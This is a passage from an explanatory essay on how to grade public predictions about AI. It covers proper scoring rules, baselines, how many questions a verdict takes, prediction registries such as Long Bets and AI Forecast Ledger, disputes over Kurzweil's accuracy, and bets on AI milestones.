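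|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.100 | 0.300 | Infinite | Infinite |
| 1% | 0.098 | 0.294 | 0.47 | 1.39 |
| 5% | 0.093 | 0.273 | 0.35 | 0.93 |
| For comparison, 50% every time | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The Brier score hardly depends on what probability "never" is taken to mean. With one failure in ten, the columnist easily beats someone who always says 50%, and with three failures the columnist loses on every reading. The log score is more sensitive. With one failure in ten, the columnist beats the 50% forecaster if "never" means 1% or 5%, but gets an infinitely bad score if it means 0%, so a grader who reports only the log score for 0% has in effect decided the result in advance.

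If the columnist won't give a number, the grader can publish the scores for both 1% and 5% and see whether the verdict changes. Reading the claim as 0% would be unreasonable, but reading it as much more than 5% would fail to hold the columnist to what they wrote.

We can now score the columnist who wrote that AI would never prove a major open theorem. Being 99% sure that it wouldn't happen in the next 20 years implied a 0.15% chance that it would happen within three. Given AI's result on the Jacobian conjecture, the answer to the question about Smale's list is yes, as long as nobody gave the model the key idea. In that case, the columnist's Brier score is 0.997 and the log score is 6.5. If the columnist had been only 90% sure about the 20 years, the three-year chance would have been 1.6%, and the scores would have been 0.968 and 4.1. A rival who gave a 20% chance would score 0.64 and 1.6.

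None of these scores is good, but the rival gave the actual result about 130 times the probability that the columnist did. A reader who had trusted both equally should now trust the rival's view of this question far more, even after only one event. If the answer had been no, the columnist would have scored almost exactly 0 and the rival 0.04. That would have been only weak evidence for the columnist, because the rival also expected a no.

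### Calibration, discrimination and difficulty

A single average can hide why a forecaster did well or badly. In 1973 Allan Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − discrimination.

Uncertainty depends only on the questions. If a share *r* of the events happen, uncertainty equals *r*(1 − *r*), which is largest when half of them do. To find the calibration error, the grader groups forecasts with the same probability, such as all the 60% forecasts, and squares the gap between that probability and the share of those events that happened. To find discrimination, the grader squares the gap between each group's share and the overall share. The grader then averages each measure over the groups, weighting each group by its size.

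Suppose 30 of 100 AI milestones arrive on time, so the uncertainty is 0.21. One forecaster says 30% for every milestone. A second gives 60% to 40 likelier milestones, of which 24 arrive, and 10% to the other 60, of which six arrive. A third sorts the milestones into the same two groups but says 90% for the first and "never" (0% in the table) for the second. A fourth says "never" for every milestone.

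| Forecasts | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.210 |
| 60% or 10% | 0 | 0.060 | 0.150 |
| 90% or 0% | 0.042 | 0.060 | 0.192 |
| 0% every time | 0.090 | 0 | 0.300 |

The forecaster who says 90% or "never" knows as much as the one who says 60% or 10%, but exaggeration wastes most of that knowledge. Readers who noticed the pattern could still use those forecasts by treating them as less extreme. Someone who says "never" to everything, or always says 30%, tells readers nothing about which milestones are likelier, even though the 30% forecaster is perfectly calibrated.

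Two forecasters can also reach almost the same score in different ways. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, simulated several AI forecasters, including two with Brier scores of 0.195 and 0.196, one of which discriminated better while the other was better calibrated. For real commentators, separate measures of discrimination and calibration are often too noisy to use. If a columnist has made only five forecasts of about 80%, one surprise changes the share that came true by 20 percentage points.

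### What to compare a score with

A Brier score is hard to interpret unless you know how hard the questions were. If only 1% of the events on a list happen, someone who says 1% every time scores 0.0099, which is nearly perfect but takes no insight into any particular event. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) reported a score of 0.135 for OpenAI's o3 model. Earlier studies had reported 0.149 for one human crowd and 0.121 for another, but each score comes from a different set of questions, so they can't show whether o3 was better than either crowd.

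The usual remedy is to score a baseline on the same questions. The easiest baseline to beat is saying 50% every time. A better one is the rate at which similar events have happened in the past, which meteorologists call climatology. For benchmark scores, the baseline could be a continuation of the past trend, and for widely discussed questions it could be a crowd's median forecast or a market price. The Brier skill score, which *Skill of data based predictions versus dynamical models* (2013) applies to temperature forecasts, gives the improvement as a fraction of the baseline's score. The forecaster who said 60% or 10% scored 0.150, while always forecasting the overall rate of 30% would have scored 0.210, so the improvement was 29%. This baseline is demanding because nobody knew the overall rate in advance.

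AI forecasters may make good baselines for public claims, because they can answer any question on the day someone makes the claim. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes one whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters on questions from ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark. An AI forecaster would have to answer before the outcome is known, because a model trained on later news might reproduce the outcome from its training data. It could also repeat common mistakes about AI, so beating it wouldn't prove that a commentator had foreseen much.

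Graders can instead adjust scores directly for difficulty. According to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), ForecastBench's leaderboard used a Brier score adjusted for each question's estimated difficulty until March 2026, then switched to an index based on that score. The adjustment helps when forecasters have answered different questions, but the result depends on how accurate the difficulty estimates are.

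Some ways of comparing forecasts undo the benefit of a proper rule. Earthquake researchers have ranked forecasts with a gambling score, in which forecasters stake their probabilities and those who gave the outcome a higher chance than average gain points from the others. Serafini and colleagues proved that with three or more competitors, an honest forecast no longer generally has the best expected score. The score also misleads when researchers use it to compare each forecast with a fixed reference. If the true chance is 0.1% and the reference is 0.4%, a forecast of 0% has a better expected score than the correct 0.1%. In a field where most people overestimated the chance of a breakthrough, this method would favor a forecast of "never" over the correct probability.

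Subtracting the baseline's score avoids the problem, because a forecaster can't change the number that the grader subtracts. Metaculus' Peer score takes a forecaster's log score on each question and subtracts the average of everyone else's, so graders can also use it to compare people who answered different questions.

### Which forecasts count

Forecasters often revise their forecasts, so whoever scores them has to decide which ones count. Metaculus averages scores over the time a question is open. In its example, a question stays open for five days, and someone joins on the second day at 40%, moves to 70% on the third, keeps that forecast on the fourth, and ends at 80%. Metaculus scores each day separately, counts the missing first day as zero, and averages all five. This rewards people for following the news, which suits Metaculus because it wants current forecasts. But it acknowledges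 that someone with good judgment and little spare time can do badly, and it has considered scoring everyone at a single early moment instead.

When a commentator makes a claim in a column and moves on, the grader should usually score it as of a single date, the day it appeared, and compare it with a baseline from that day. A later revision is a new forecast, so when Elon Musk moved his date for AI smarter than any human, the old date still counted.

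Graders should wait until a deadline has passed and then score all the questions with that deadline together. By 2026, a question such as "Will AI do this before 2030?" can have settled only as a yes, so grading just the settled questions would overrate the people who expected the most from AI. The theorem question settled 17 months early, so the columnist's bad score on it should be counted with the scores on other claims that run to the end of 2027, including any that come true.

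Metaculus faces the same problem within each question. When a question settles early, it gives everyone a score of zero for the remaining time and includes that time in the average. People who were right sometimes complain that their scores are too small. Without the rule, though, a forecaster could predict nearly 100% at first, when the question can only settle as yes, and lower the number near the deadline.

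An average score also rewards people for sticking to easy questions. According to *Scoring Rules*, a page on the Alignment Forum, comparing people with the crowd encourages them to answer only when they think they know more than the crowd. Adding up points instead encourages people to answer more questions. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reports an objection to Metaculus' old points system, under which a forecast on some questions could earn points even if it was as wrong as possible. The system encouraged honest probabilities, but it also encouraged people to answer as many of those questions as they could with little thought.

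When Metaculus tried ranking people by their average Peer score, the winners had each answered fewer than five questions and had been very lucky. It then tried requiring 30 questions, and the winners had answered barely more than 30. It finally settled on adding imaginary questions, scored at zero, to any record shorter than 40 questions to bring it up to 40. A ranking of commentators could use the same method, which would keep someone with three lucky answers from placing above someone with a good record over 50 questions.

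Graders can also bias the result if they look back only at events that surprised everyone. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) points out that the public often judges forecasts only after a disaster, which rewards forecasters for predicting disaster every time. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) cites specialists who recently made the same mistake when comparing weather models, scoring only the forecasts issued when extreme weather occurred. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that the bias also harms careful forecasters, because anyone who correctly gave a rare event a low probability looks wrong whenever it happens.

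Scoring forecasters on a list of AI's greatest surprises favors those who give every achievement a high probability. The experts beat the superforecasters on the olympiad question, but someone who had given 95% to every imaginable AI achievement would have beaten both. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the two groups were about equally accurate across all the tournament's settled questions.

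### How many questions a verdict takes

Suppose that 30% of the events on a list happen, and that nobody can tell in advance which ones. One forecaster says 30% every time and another says 5%. The second is badly overconfident, but on most questions has the better score. When an event doesn't happen, which is 70% of the time, the 5% forecast scores 0.0025 and the 30% forecast 0.09. When an event does happen, the scores are 0.9025 and 0.49. On average the overconfident forecaster loses by

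0.3 × 0.4125 − 0.7 × 0.0875 = 0.0625 per question.

The difference varies a lot from question to question. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov give its standard deviation as twice the gap between the forecasts times the square root of *r*(1 − *r*), where *r* is the true rate. Here that is 2 × 0.25 × √0.21, or about 0.23. Dividing this by √*n* gives the standard error of the average over *n* independent questions, which measures how much luck affects that average. For the expected difference of 0.0625 to be two standard errors, *n* must be about (2 × 0.23 / 0.0625)², or roughly 54 questions.

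Even with 54 questions, a gap that large would appear only about half the time, and an 80% chance of seeing one requires nearly 110. With only ten questions, the overconfident forecaster would still have the better score about 15% of the time. The log score detects this kind of overconfidence with fewer questions, about 36 compared with 54 for the Brier score.

Smaller differences take far more forecasts to detect. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that detecting an average advantage of 0.02 over a market takes 348 forecasts, and an advantage of 0.01 takes about 1,400. They assume that the outcomes are independent and close to 50-50, and that the forecaster typically differs from the market by 15 percentage points.

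But AI outcomes aren't independent. Suppose the questions come in groups of four, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group and none between groups. The number of questions needed then rises from 54 to 135. If every pair of questions has a correlation of 0.1, a thousand questions provide no more information than ten independent ones. Asking about more benchmarks in the same year therefore helps much less than asking about different subjects over many years. Metaculus usually gives questions in a tournament less weight if they are highly correlated with others.

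Few commentators have made anywhere near that many gradable claims. Even the State of AI Report's 69 graded predictions lack probabilities, and many of Gary Marcus's claims are about faults that AI already has. For most commentators, nobody knows yet whether they do better than a sensible baseline. To allow for this uncertainty, Serafini and colleagues recommend calculating a range for the true difference between two forecasters and expressing no preference if the range includes zero.

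Categorical claims are easier to test. If someone makes ten independent claims with 99% confidence, the chance that two or more fail is only 0.4%, so two failures are strong evidence of overconfidence. If "never" meant 95% confidence, the chance is about 9% and the evidence is much weaker. The claims also may not be independent, since one breakthrough could have caused both failures. A small record can show overconfidence even when it is much too small to show who is the better forecaster.

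### Errors that cost more than others

Critics of scoring object that it ignores which errors matter. A forecaster who is slightly wrong about 50 product launches and right about a dangerous cyberattack may be more useful than one with the opposite record, but can easily have a worse average score. The same objection applies to scoring probabilities. Suppose a government would prepare for an AI-run cyberattack if its chance were above 5%. Moving a forecast from 2.3% to 8.6% would change the government's decision, while moving it from 30% to 60% would not. But if the attack doesn't happen, the first change raises the forecaster's Brier score (lower is better) by only 0.007, and the second raises it by 0.27.

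One reply is to score the decision a forecast leads to. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) describes proper scores built around a threshold for action. With a threshold of 5%, a forecast that leads to needless preparation gets a penalty of 5, and one that leaves the government unprepared gets a penalty of 95. Counting hits is the special case with a threshold of 50%. The Brier score weights all thresholds from 0% to 100% equally, while the log score gives more weight to those near the ends, which is a good reason to prefer the log score for rare disasters. A score that uses only the 5% threshold treats 6% and 90% as the same forecast, so it works best alongside a Brier or log score.

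Graders can also give important questions more weight, and forecasters will still do best by being honest if the weights are fixed in advance. If graders choose the weights afterward, they will tend to favor questions with dramatic outcomes, which again rewards people who always predict drama. People will disagree about the weights, since an investor and a health minister have different things to lose. If the grader publishes every forecast and outcome, each of them can recalculate the scores with their own weights.

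No weighting of the scores can make up for the lack of data on events that have never happened. Waghmare and Ziegel describe a proof that, under weak conditions, two forecasts of a quantity can have almost the same expected score and still differ fundamentally about its most extreme values. A good record of forecasting benchmarks and product launches is therefore only weak evidence that a forecaster is right about the chance of a catastrophe.

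## Building a public record of predictions

A prediction registry is a public, dated record of predictions and their outcomes. It has to cover many years, because few commentators have made enough gradable claims to be scored fairly. Whoever runs it has to decide whose claims to include, who grades them, how the people being graded can respond, and who pays to keep the site running. The choice of claims matters most, because even perfect grading can't correct a biased selection.

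### Volunteers and conscripts

Long Bets, one of the older registries, includes only predictions that people choose to submit. Stewart Brand and Kevin Kelly founded it in 2002, and the Long Now Foundation runs it. Kelly writes in *The Million Dollar Long Bet* that keeping a public roster should encourage people to predict responsibly. According to Avoision's blog post *Long Bets* (2013), only members of the foundation can publish a prediction, and they pay $50. The prediction must run for at least two years, concern something "societally or scientifically important" and come with an argument, and a moderator must approve it. A challenger can then bet against it.

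The first prediction on the site is about AI. The futurist Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires a machine to pass for a human in conversation. Kurzweil (2010) says in *How My Predictions Are Faring* that they put up $20,000 and negotiated elaborate rules for the test.

Rules like these produce precise claims from people who are prepared to defend them, but a columnist who doesn't want a record can stay away. Volunteers may also be unusually careful. Cold Takes reports that users of PredictionBook, a site where people track their own forecasts, are well calibrated as a group except when they are very confident, but the same may not be true of newspaper columnists. According to Gwern's *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, Long Bets never really caught on, partly because its website was almost unusable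 for several years, though it still runs and settles bets.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions on January 1, 2018, and grades it himself every year. He explains his labels in *Predictions scorecard 2023 January 01* (Brooks, 2023). "BY 2018" means by the end of 2018, "NET 2019" means no earlier than 2019, and "NIML", for "not in my lifetime", means not before 2050. With the last two labels, he can put a date on a limit claim.

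Other registries enter people without asking them. Metaculus' *Public Figure Predictions* collected testable claims from the news, such as Elon Musk's claim that a SpaceX rocket would carry passengers around the moon in 2023. Each entry had a quotation and a link to its source. Users could suggest new figures, who got a page once Metaculus had accepted three submissions about them. Users could also link a claim to a forecasting question, ideally one with exactly the same settlement criteria, so that readers could compare the claim with the crowd's forecast and see how bold it was. Joe Biden, for example, took little risk as a forecaster when he said he planned to run for reelection. But Metaculus left readers to judge accuracy for themselves. It labels the feature "experimental" on the landing page, and it is unclear whether anyone still maintains it.

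Two registries cover only AI. By its own account, AI Forecast Ledger logs "the loudest public predictions" and grades them against dated evidence. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions takes submissions from the public but has no label for a prediction that came true.

| Registry | Whose claims | Who grades | Can a hit appear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long Bets | Members who volunteer | The foundation, if the two sides disagree | Yes |
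| Brooks's scorecard | His own | Brooks | Yes |
| Public Figure Predictions | People in the news | Readers | Yes |
| AI Forecast Ledger | The loudest forecasters | The site, with a check by two language models | Yes |
| Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions | Well-known figures | The site | No |

A more ambitious registry would gather predictions from interviews, podcasts and posts as well as from forecasting sites, and give every influential person a single page. That would cover the people who now avoid any record. Grading only clear claims would create a new unfairness, because vague speakers would never be marked wrong. Grading vague claims on a general impression would avoid that, but the grader's opinion of the speaker could easily decide the result.

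### What a list of missed deadlines leaves out

On September 4, 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had 11 forecasts, of which five had settled and one had come true. The four misses were Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists, Dario Amodei's about code, Musk's about AI smarter than any human, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. When Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts that autumn, he found that most people had expected too little of AI, whereas a visitor to the ledger would conclude that people expect far too much.

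One problem is that five forecasts are very few. Even in a random sample, one hit in five would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 72%. These five aren't a random sample, because the predictions that get the most attention tend to be bold claims about when a capability will arrive, while a survey respondent who expects a result in 2054 gets little attention.

The larger problem is that a forecaster can expect progress to be much slower than it is without ever missing a deadline. Suppose 100 people predicted when AI would first do some task, and it did so in the middle of 2026. Twenty had said by the end of 2025, ten by the end of 2026, and 70 by 2035. A list of missed deadlines would include only the 20 who were too optimistic. It would leave out the 70 who were nine years too slow, and a registry that grades only whether something happened "by" a date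 would count them as right.

AI Forecast Ledger shows the same gap in its only hit. It credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, with forecasting that an AI would win gold at the mathematical olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky had a bet on this with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, but AI Forecast Ledger doesn't count Christiano's side as a miss. Counting it would have lowered the hit rate only from one in five to one in six, but it would have added an error in the other direction, a forecast that underestimated AI progress.

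A list of missed deadlines also can't include an undated "never". The columnist who wrote that AI would never prove a major open theorem wouldn't appear on it, even after AI settled the Jacobian conjecture, because the claim had no deadline. A list of all settled claims can include an undated "never", but only as a failure. Readers therefore need to know which kind of list they are looking at before they count the optimists and pessimists.

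Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) exists in three versions, which list 23, 29 and 44 misses and all stop at August 28, 2026. The version with 44 counts every statement, including six by Musk, while the other two count one per person. The 44 statements come from 30 people, so the counting rule explains nearly all of the increase from 29 to 44. The increase from 23 to 29 came from including more people. None of the three numbers is a failure rate, because the lists leave out predictions that came true.

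Only two of the 44 misses were too pessimistic. One was Brooks's prediction that by 2020 the popular press would be reporting the end of the deep-learning era. The other entry, on Hubert Dreyfus and chess, repeats the popular misreading of his 1965 paper. The count is weak evidence that doubters are seldom wrong, because the list leaves out most doubters and the Dreyfus entry is questionable.

Several such lists aren't independent evidence either, because one can rely on another. Keenable's shortest version, for example, cites the Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions for Hinton's miss. The Archive sometimes adds a deadline that the speaker didn't give. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng said that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a person under a second, "either now or in the near future". The Archive gives this prediction a deadline of 2021 and marks it false. Keenable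 also includes it, but warns that "near future" is harder to test than a dated product launch.

### Choosing claims before knowing how they turned out

The remedy is to choose the sources before searching them for predictions. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote *The track record of futurists seems fine*, asked the research group Arb to grade predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb gathered 475 files covering about a third of their nonfiction, then used pattern-matching and manual inspection to extract every prediction it could find. It excluded their fiction, so the famous inventions in their novels didn't count in their favor.

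In *Futurist predictions*, Dan Luu took a similar precaution when grading other futurists, starting from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists instead of picking them personally. To avoid cherry-picking, Luu graded a book by the physicist Michio Kaku from the first page to somewhere in the middle, and found that 3% of the predictions had come true. But every futurist on the list who could be graded did badly, so Luu added some more accurate forecasters from memory for comparison, and acknowledged that this could bias the result.

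A registry needs a rule for what counts as a prediction as well as a rule for where to look. Luu objects that Arb marked as "unambiguously right" a passage saying that something "may well" happen, and another that consisted mostly of questions about computers in professional sports. Neither passage could have turned out wrong, so counting them raises a person's score. Dropping such passages, as Luu did, can leave a cautious writer with only their boldest sentences on the record. Either rule is defensible if the registry states it in advance and applies it to everyone.

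### Ray Kurzweil's 86% and Dan Luu's 7%

Kurzweil says that 86% of his predictions were right and Luu puts the figure at 7%, but the two numbers describe different lists of predictions. People often treat them as conflicting assessments of the same list, as Luu did in a later post about Ed Zitron.

Kurzweil graded the 147 predictions for 2009 in his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He found 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and three wrong, and combined the first two groups to get 86%. Luu graded a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions, with target dates from 1985 to at least 2019. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had cited that list in support of the 86%. Luu considered 59 of the predictions gradable and found four of them right. Including some doubtful cases would make it seven of 62, or 11%.

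In *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013), two groups of volunteers graded the same book that Kurzweil did, rating its predictions on a five-point scale from "true" to "false". IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports another count that Kurzweil himself had published.

| Grader | Predictions | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, other count | 108 from the book | 94%, including "essentially correct" |
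| Kurzweil, 2010 essay | 147 from the book | 86%, including "essentially correct" |
| Armstrong's direct volunteers | 172 from the book | 42%, including "weakly true" |
| Armstrong's second group | 172 from the book | 30%, including "weakly true" |
| Luu | 59 from Wikipedia's list | 7% |

Kurzweil mostly uses "essentially correct" for predictions that came true a year or two late. He defends counting them by pointing out that his critics say he is off by decades, or that the events will never happen, rather than that he is off by a few years. If a computer passes the Turing test in 2033, he argues, Kapor will have won the bet but Kurzweil will have had the better picture of the future. That is reasonable, and a registry can accommodate it by recording both the miss and the date when the event finally happened. But late arrivals explain little of the gap between Kurzweil's figure and the volunteers',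 since his is still 78% without them.

Most of the gap comes from how generously Kurzweil interpreted his own predictions. He had predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewelry, and he marked this correct because people wore iPods on their sleeves and could buy a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He had also predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, and counted cameras and music players as portable computers. Kurzweil argues that readers shouldn't use the marketing categories of 2010 to interpret a prediction from the 1990s. He is right, but a forecaster who grades his own work can make the same allowance whenever it helps him.

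The graders also divided the book differently, so they counted 108, 147 and 172 predictions in the same text. In one passage, Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers pointed out in the comments that this counted as two predictions, one false and one true. The passage scores 50% when split this way but would have failed as a single prediction.

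Strict graders have to make judgments too. Luu marked a prediction that phones would translate between callers in the early 2000s as false, and wrote in 2022 that such translation was still "comically bad". But a commenter on Armstrong's post who looked over Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 thought the one about translation apps for ordinary conversation had recently come true. Results also depend on how graders' votes are combined. Volunteers later rated 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, and *Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, a reply to Luu, combined their votes in four ways. It counted three predictions as true if the average rating had to round to "true", six if the median had to be "true", eight under a looser cutoff for the average, and 14 if "true" only had to be the most common rating.

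For the 2009 predictions, the volunteers' 30% to 42% is better evidence than Kurzweil's 86%, because they graded the same book with less at stake. Luu's 7% isn't a substitute for either figure, since it covers other predictions and counts near misses as wrong. Kurzweil isn't the only futurist to grade himself kindly. In AndyHinesight's *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, another reports being 66% correct and 22% "essentially correct". But self-grading doesn't always inflate a score. Luu credited the programmer Steve Yegge with about half of nine predictions, and Yegge thought readers had been too generous and gave himself a lower mark.

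### Grading with language models

Most registries are small because grading predictions by hand is slow. Language models can read years of columns in an afternoon, and they have graded more than 2,000 of Gary Marcus's claims, though no human checked those verdicts. AI Forecast Ledger uses two models, DeepSeek V4 and Grok, to check its verdicts blind, but it doesn't report an error rate, which readers need to judge how reliable such grades are.

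Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than it looks. If each is wrong about 10% of yes-or-no verdicts and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong about the same claim only 1% of the time. But models learn from much of the same text, so they may share mistakes, and in the worst case both will be wrong 10% of the time. They can also both answer the wrong question, as they did when they graded Hinton's forecast under a rule based on the number of radiologists instead of how well machines read scans.

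Even a low error rate in grading can harm someone with a good record. Suppose a critic has made 1,000 gradable claims, 900 right and 100 wrong, and a model misjudges 5% of each group. The critic's page will list 95 real misses and 45 false ones, so almost a third of the list will be wrong. For a forecaster who was wrong half the time, only 5% of the list would be wrong.

A registry can estimate the model's error rate by having people grade a random sample of predictions without seeing the model's verdicts. If they find five errors in 100 verdicts, the true rate is probably between 2% and 11%. Checking only the verdicts that someone complains about would take less work, but it would miss most of the predictions wrongly marked as hits, because people rarely complain about those.

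Missed claims are harder to detect than wrong grades, but a method ecologists use to count fish can estimate how many there are. Suppose a model finds 80 predictions in a year of columns, and a person working separately finds 60, of which 48 are also on the model's list. The model found 48 of the 60 that the person found, or 80%, so its own 80 are probably about 80% of the total, which would be about 100. If both tend to notice the most striking claims, the real total is higher, and most of the missed claims are dull.

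If a registry publishes its raw data, outsiders also have a chance to catch clerical errors before they become accepted facts. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reported that experts' predictions about the arrival of AI were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) traced this finding to a spreadsheet mistake, and both researchers agreed. World Monitor, a company that publishes scores for its own forecasts, has told users not to rely on the scores while its record is being audited.

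### Sources, replies and upkeep

A registry needs its own copies of sources because web pages change. Luu could grade the list Diamandis cited only because the Internet Archive had saved the Wikipedia page as it was at the time. AI Forecast Ledger rightly links to an archived copy of each source, but the copy should be of the original statement where one exists. For Hinton's 2016 remark, the registry archived a 2022 university magazine article that quotes him. The quotation may well be accurate, but readers have to look elsewhere for what he said just before and after it.

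AI Forecast Ledger also keeps a history of each entry. It added Hinton's forecast on June 24, 2026, withdrew the verdict the next day to grade the forecast more carefully, marked it wrong on July 2, and checked it against newer figures in August. Readers can see that the verdict changed and why. A silent correction would make anyone who had quoted the earlier version look dishonest.

People whose predictions are in a registry should be able to add to that history. Keenable mentions that Marvin Minsky disputed his forecast in *Life* magazine, for example, but the Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions doesn't. Kurzweil's essay is a long reply to critics, and some of it is persuasive. He complains that one critic listed three accurate predictions and five false ones but ignored nearly all the others that Kurzweil considered accurate. That objection is fair even if he graded himself generously.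 A reply shouldn't change a verdict by itself, since few people agree that they were wrong. But it can correct a misquotation, and readers can weigh the rest if it appears next to the grade.

Maintaining the record costs money until the longest prediction ends. The bet between Kurzweil and Kapor will have lasted 27 years by its deadline, longer than most websites last. Long Bets covers its costs with the publication fee and half the investment returns on the stakes. In *Long Term Bets*, jefftk calculates that on a 30-year bet, with 2% inflation and a 4% real return, the foundation would get 41% of the money. That is a lot to take from the winner's charity, but it pays for someone to review the terms and settle disputes. A registry of people who never volunteered can't charge them, so it needs a donor, a publisher or a university that will stay interested after news coverage fades.

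### A minimal specification

A small registry could avoid most of these problems with rules that fit in a paragraph:

Before the year begins, we will publish a list of 20 columns, newsletters and podcasts. Each month we will draw ten items from them at random and record every claim about what AI will or won't do. If a claim has no date, we will ask the speaker for one, and list the claim separately if we get no answer. We will write the criteria for judging each claim before the outcome is known. Two graders will judge each claim without seeing each other's verdicts, and a third will decide when they disagree. Speakers will have 30 days to reply before we publish a verdict, and we will print the reply beside it. Every page will show hits, misses, open claims and ungraded claims together.

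The random draw keeps the most publicized claims from crowding out the rest. It also includes forecasts that predicted events later than they happened, provided that the criteria cover when something will happen as well as whether it will happen by a given date. For forecasts of timing, the registry should publish the size and direction of the error.

The registry should also report how often the two graders agreed, adjusted for chance. If each marks 80% of claims as misses at random, they will still agree 68% of the time. Actual agreement of 90% would close about 69% of the gap between chance and perfect agreement, which is respectable but less impressive than the raw figure suggests. If agreement is much lower, the criteria are probably too vague, and hiring better graders won't fix that.

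If each item contained two gradable claims, the registry would collect 240 a year. If the two graders each spent 20 minutes on every claim, they would need 160 hours in total, which a newspaper's research desk or a university class could manage. Each column or podcast would contribute only about 12 claims a year, so it would take years longer to collect enough claims to assess any one commentator than to assess AI commentary as a whole.

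## Bets, prizes and rankings

A registry needs someone to go back, perhaps years later, and check what a columnist said. A bet gives the columnist's opponent a reason to check. It also makes both sides agree on terms in advance, and people who exaggerate risk losing money. But bettors want to win, so they may not always say what they believe, and a prize for the best forecaster can encourage exaggeration even though it was meant to punish it.

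### What odds reveal

Someone who is nearly certain of a claim should be willing to risk a lot to win a little. If they give the claim a probability *p*, they can expect to break even by risking *p*/(1 − *p*) dollars to win $1. At 95% that is $19, because in 20 such bets they would expect to win $1 19 times and lose $19 once.

| Confidence | Break-even stake to win $1 |
|---|---|
| 60% | $1.50 |
| 80% | $4 |
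| 95% | $19 |
| 99% | $99 |
| 99.85% | About $660 |

The last row shows the three-year forecast of the columnist who wrote that AI would never prove a major open theorem. Someone that sure should have been willing to risk $100 to win $1.

An accepted bet shows only a limit on how likely each side thinks the outcome is. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt Ellen bet $5,000 against an opponent's $25,000 that AI revenues would collapse by the end of 2026. Ellen needed a one-in-six chance of winning to break even on average. He thought his chance was about one in four, and his opponent thought it was about one in 25, but nobody could have worked out either figure from the stakes. Ellen later cut his estimate to one in eight, which made it a losing bet by his own estimate, but he stood by it.

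### A chess master and five metals

In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet John McCarthy £500 that no computer program would beat him in a match within ten years. Other researchers, including Seymour Papert, also bet against Levy, bringing the total to £1,250. In 1978 Levy beat a leading program, Chess 4.7, by three and a half games to one and a half, and won the bet.

Like Hubert Dreyfus in the same years, Levy claimed there was a limit to how well computers could play chess, but he named an opponent and set a deadline. His prediction without a deadline turned out worse. In the 1970s he also wrote that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. Deep Thought beat him in a match in 1989, and Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997.

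The best-known bet on a forecast began in 1980, when Julian Simon, an economist who expected human ingenuity to keep resources plentiful, let Paul Ehrlich choose the raw materials whose prices they would bet on. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose $200 worth each of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. If the $1,000 basket cost more in 1990, after inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if it cost less, Ehrlich would. Its price fell by more than half, and Ehrlich mailed Simon a check for $576.07.

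Simon won fairly, but he was lucky in the decade the bet covered. Economists later reran the bet over every ten-year period since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won most of them. The two men were really arguing about whether population growth would bring disaster. They bet on metals because metals have prices, but the price of tungsten is a poor measure of whether population growth is disastrous.

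### Exams and theorems

The economist Bryan Caplan, who was proud of his perfect record in public bets, thought that enthusiasm for AI looked like mass hysteria. Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, disagreed. Under the terms in Caplan's *AI Bet*, an AI of Barnett's choice will take Caplan's six most recent midterm exams by January 30, 2029, with one attempt at each. Barnett wins $500 if it gets an A on at least five, and otherwise Caplan does. Barnett paid his $500 in advance, in January 2023.

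OpenAI released GPT-4 that March. Caplan tested it on an exam for a new course, so no earlier versions could have been in its training data. He reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that it got an A and the highest score in the class. One exam didn't meet the bet's threshold of five out of six, but a bet that had looked like it would take six years was nearly over within months. By February 2025, traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, gave Caplan a 7% chance of winning.

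Barnett had been less optimistic in 2022, when he and another AI researcher, Tamay Besiroglu, bet that at most one achievement on a list would happen by the end of 2025. Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* reprints the list, which included a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad and a robot that could unload a dishwasher. One of the pair later wrote that he expected to lose, and that they hadn't looked at past trends before betting.

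By March 2025 Besiroglu was also betting on fast progress. The mathematician Daniel Litt staked $750 against Besiroglu's $250 that by 2030 AI wouldn't be able to write number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. According to *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025), the AI had to work without mathematical guidance and spend no more than $100,000 on computing per paper. Litt would judge the outcome.

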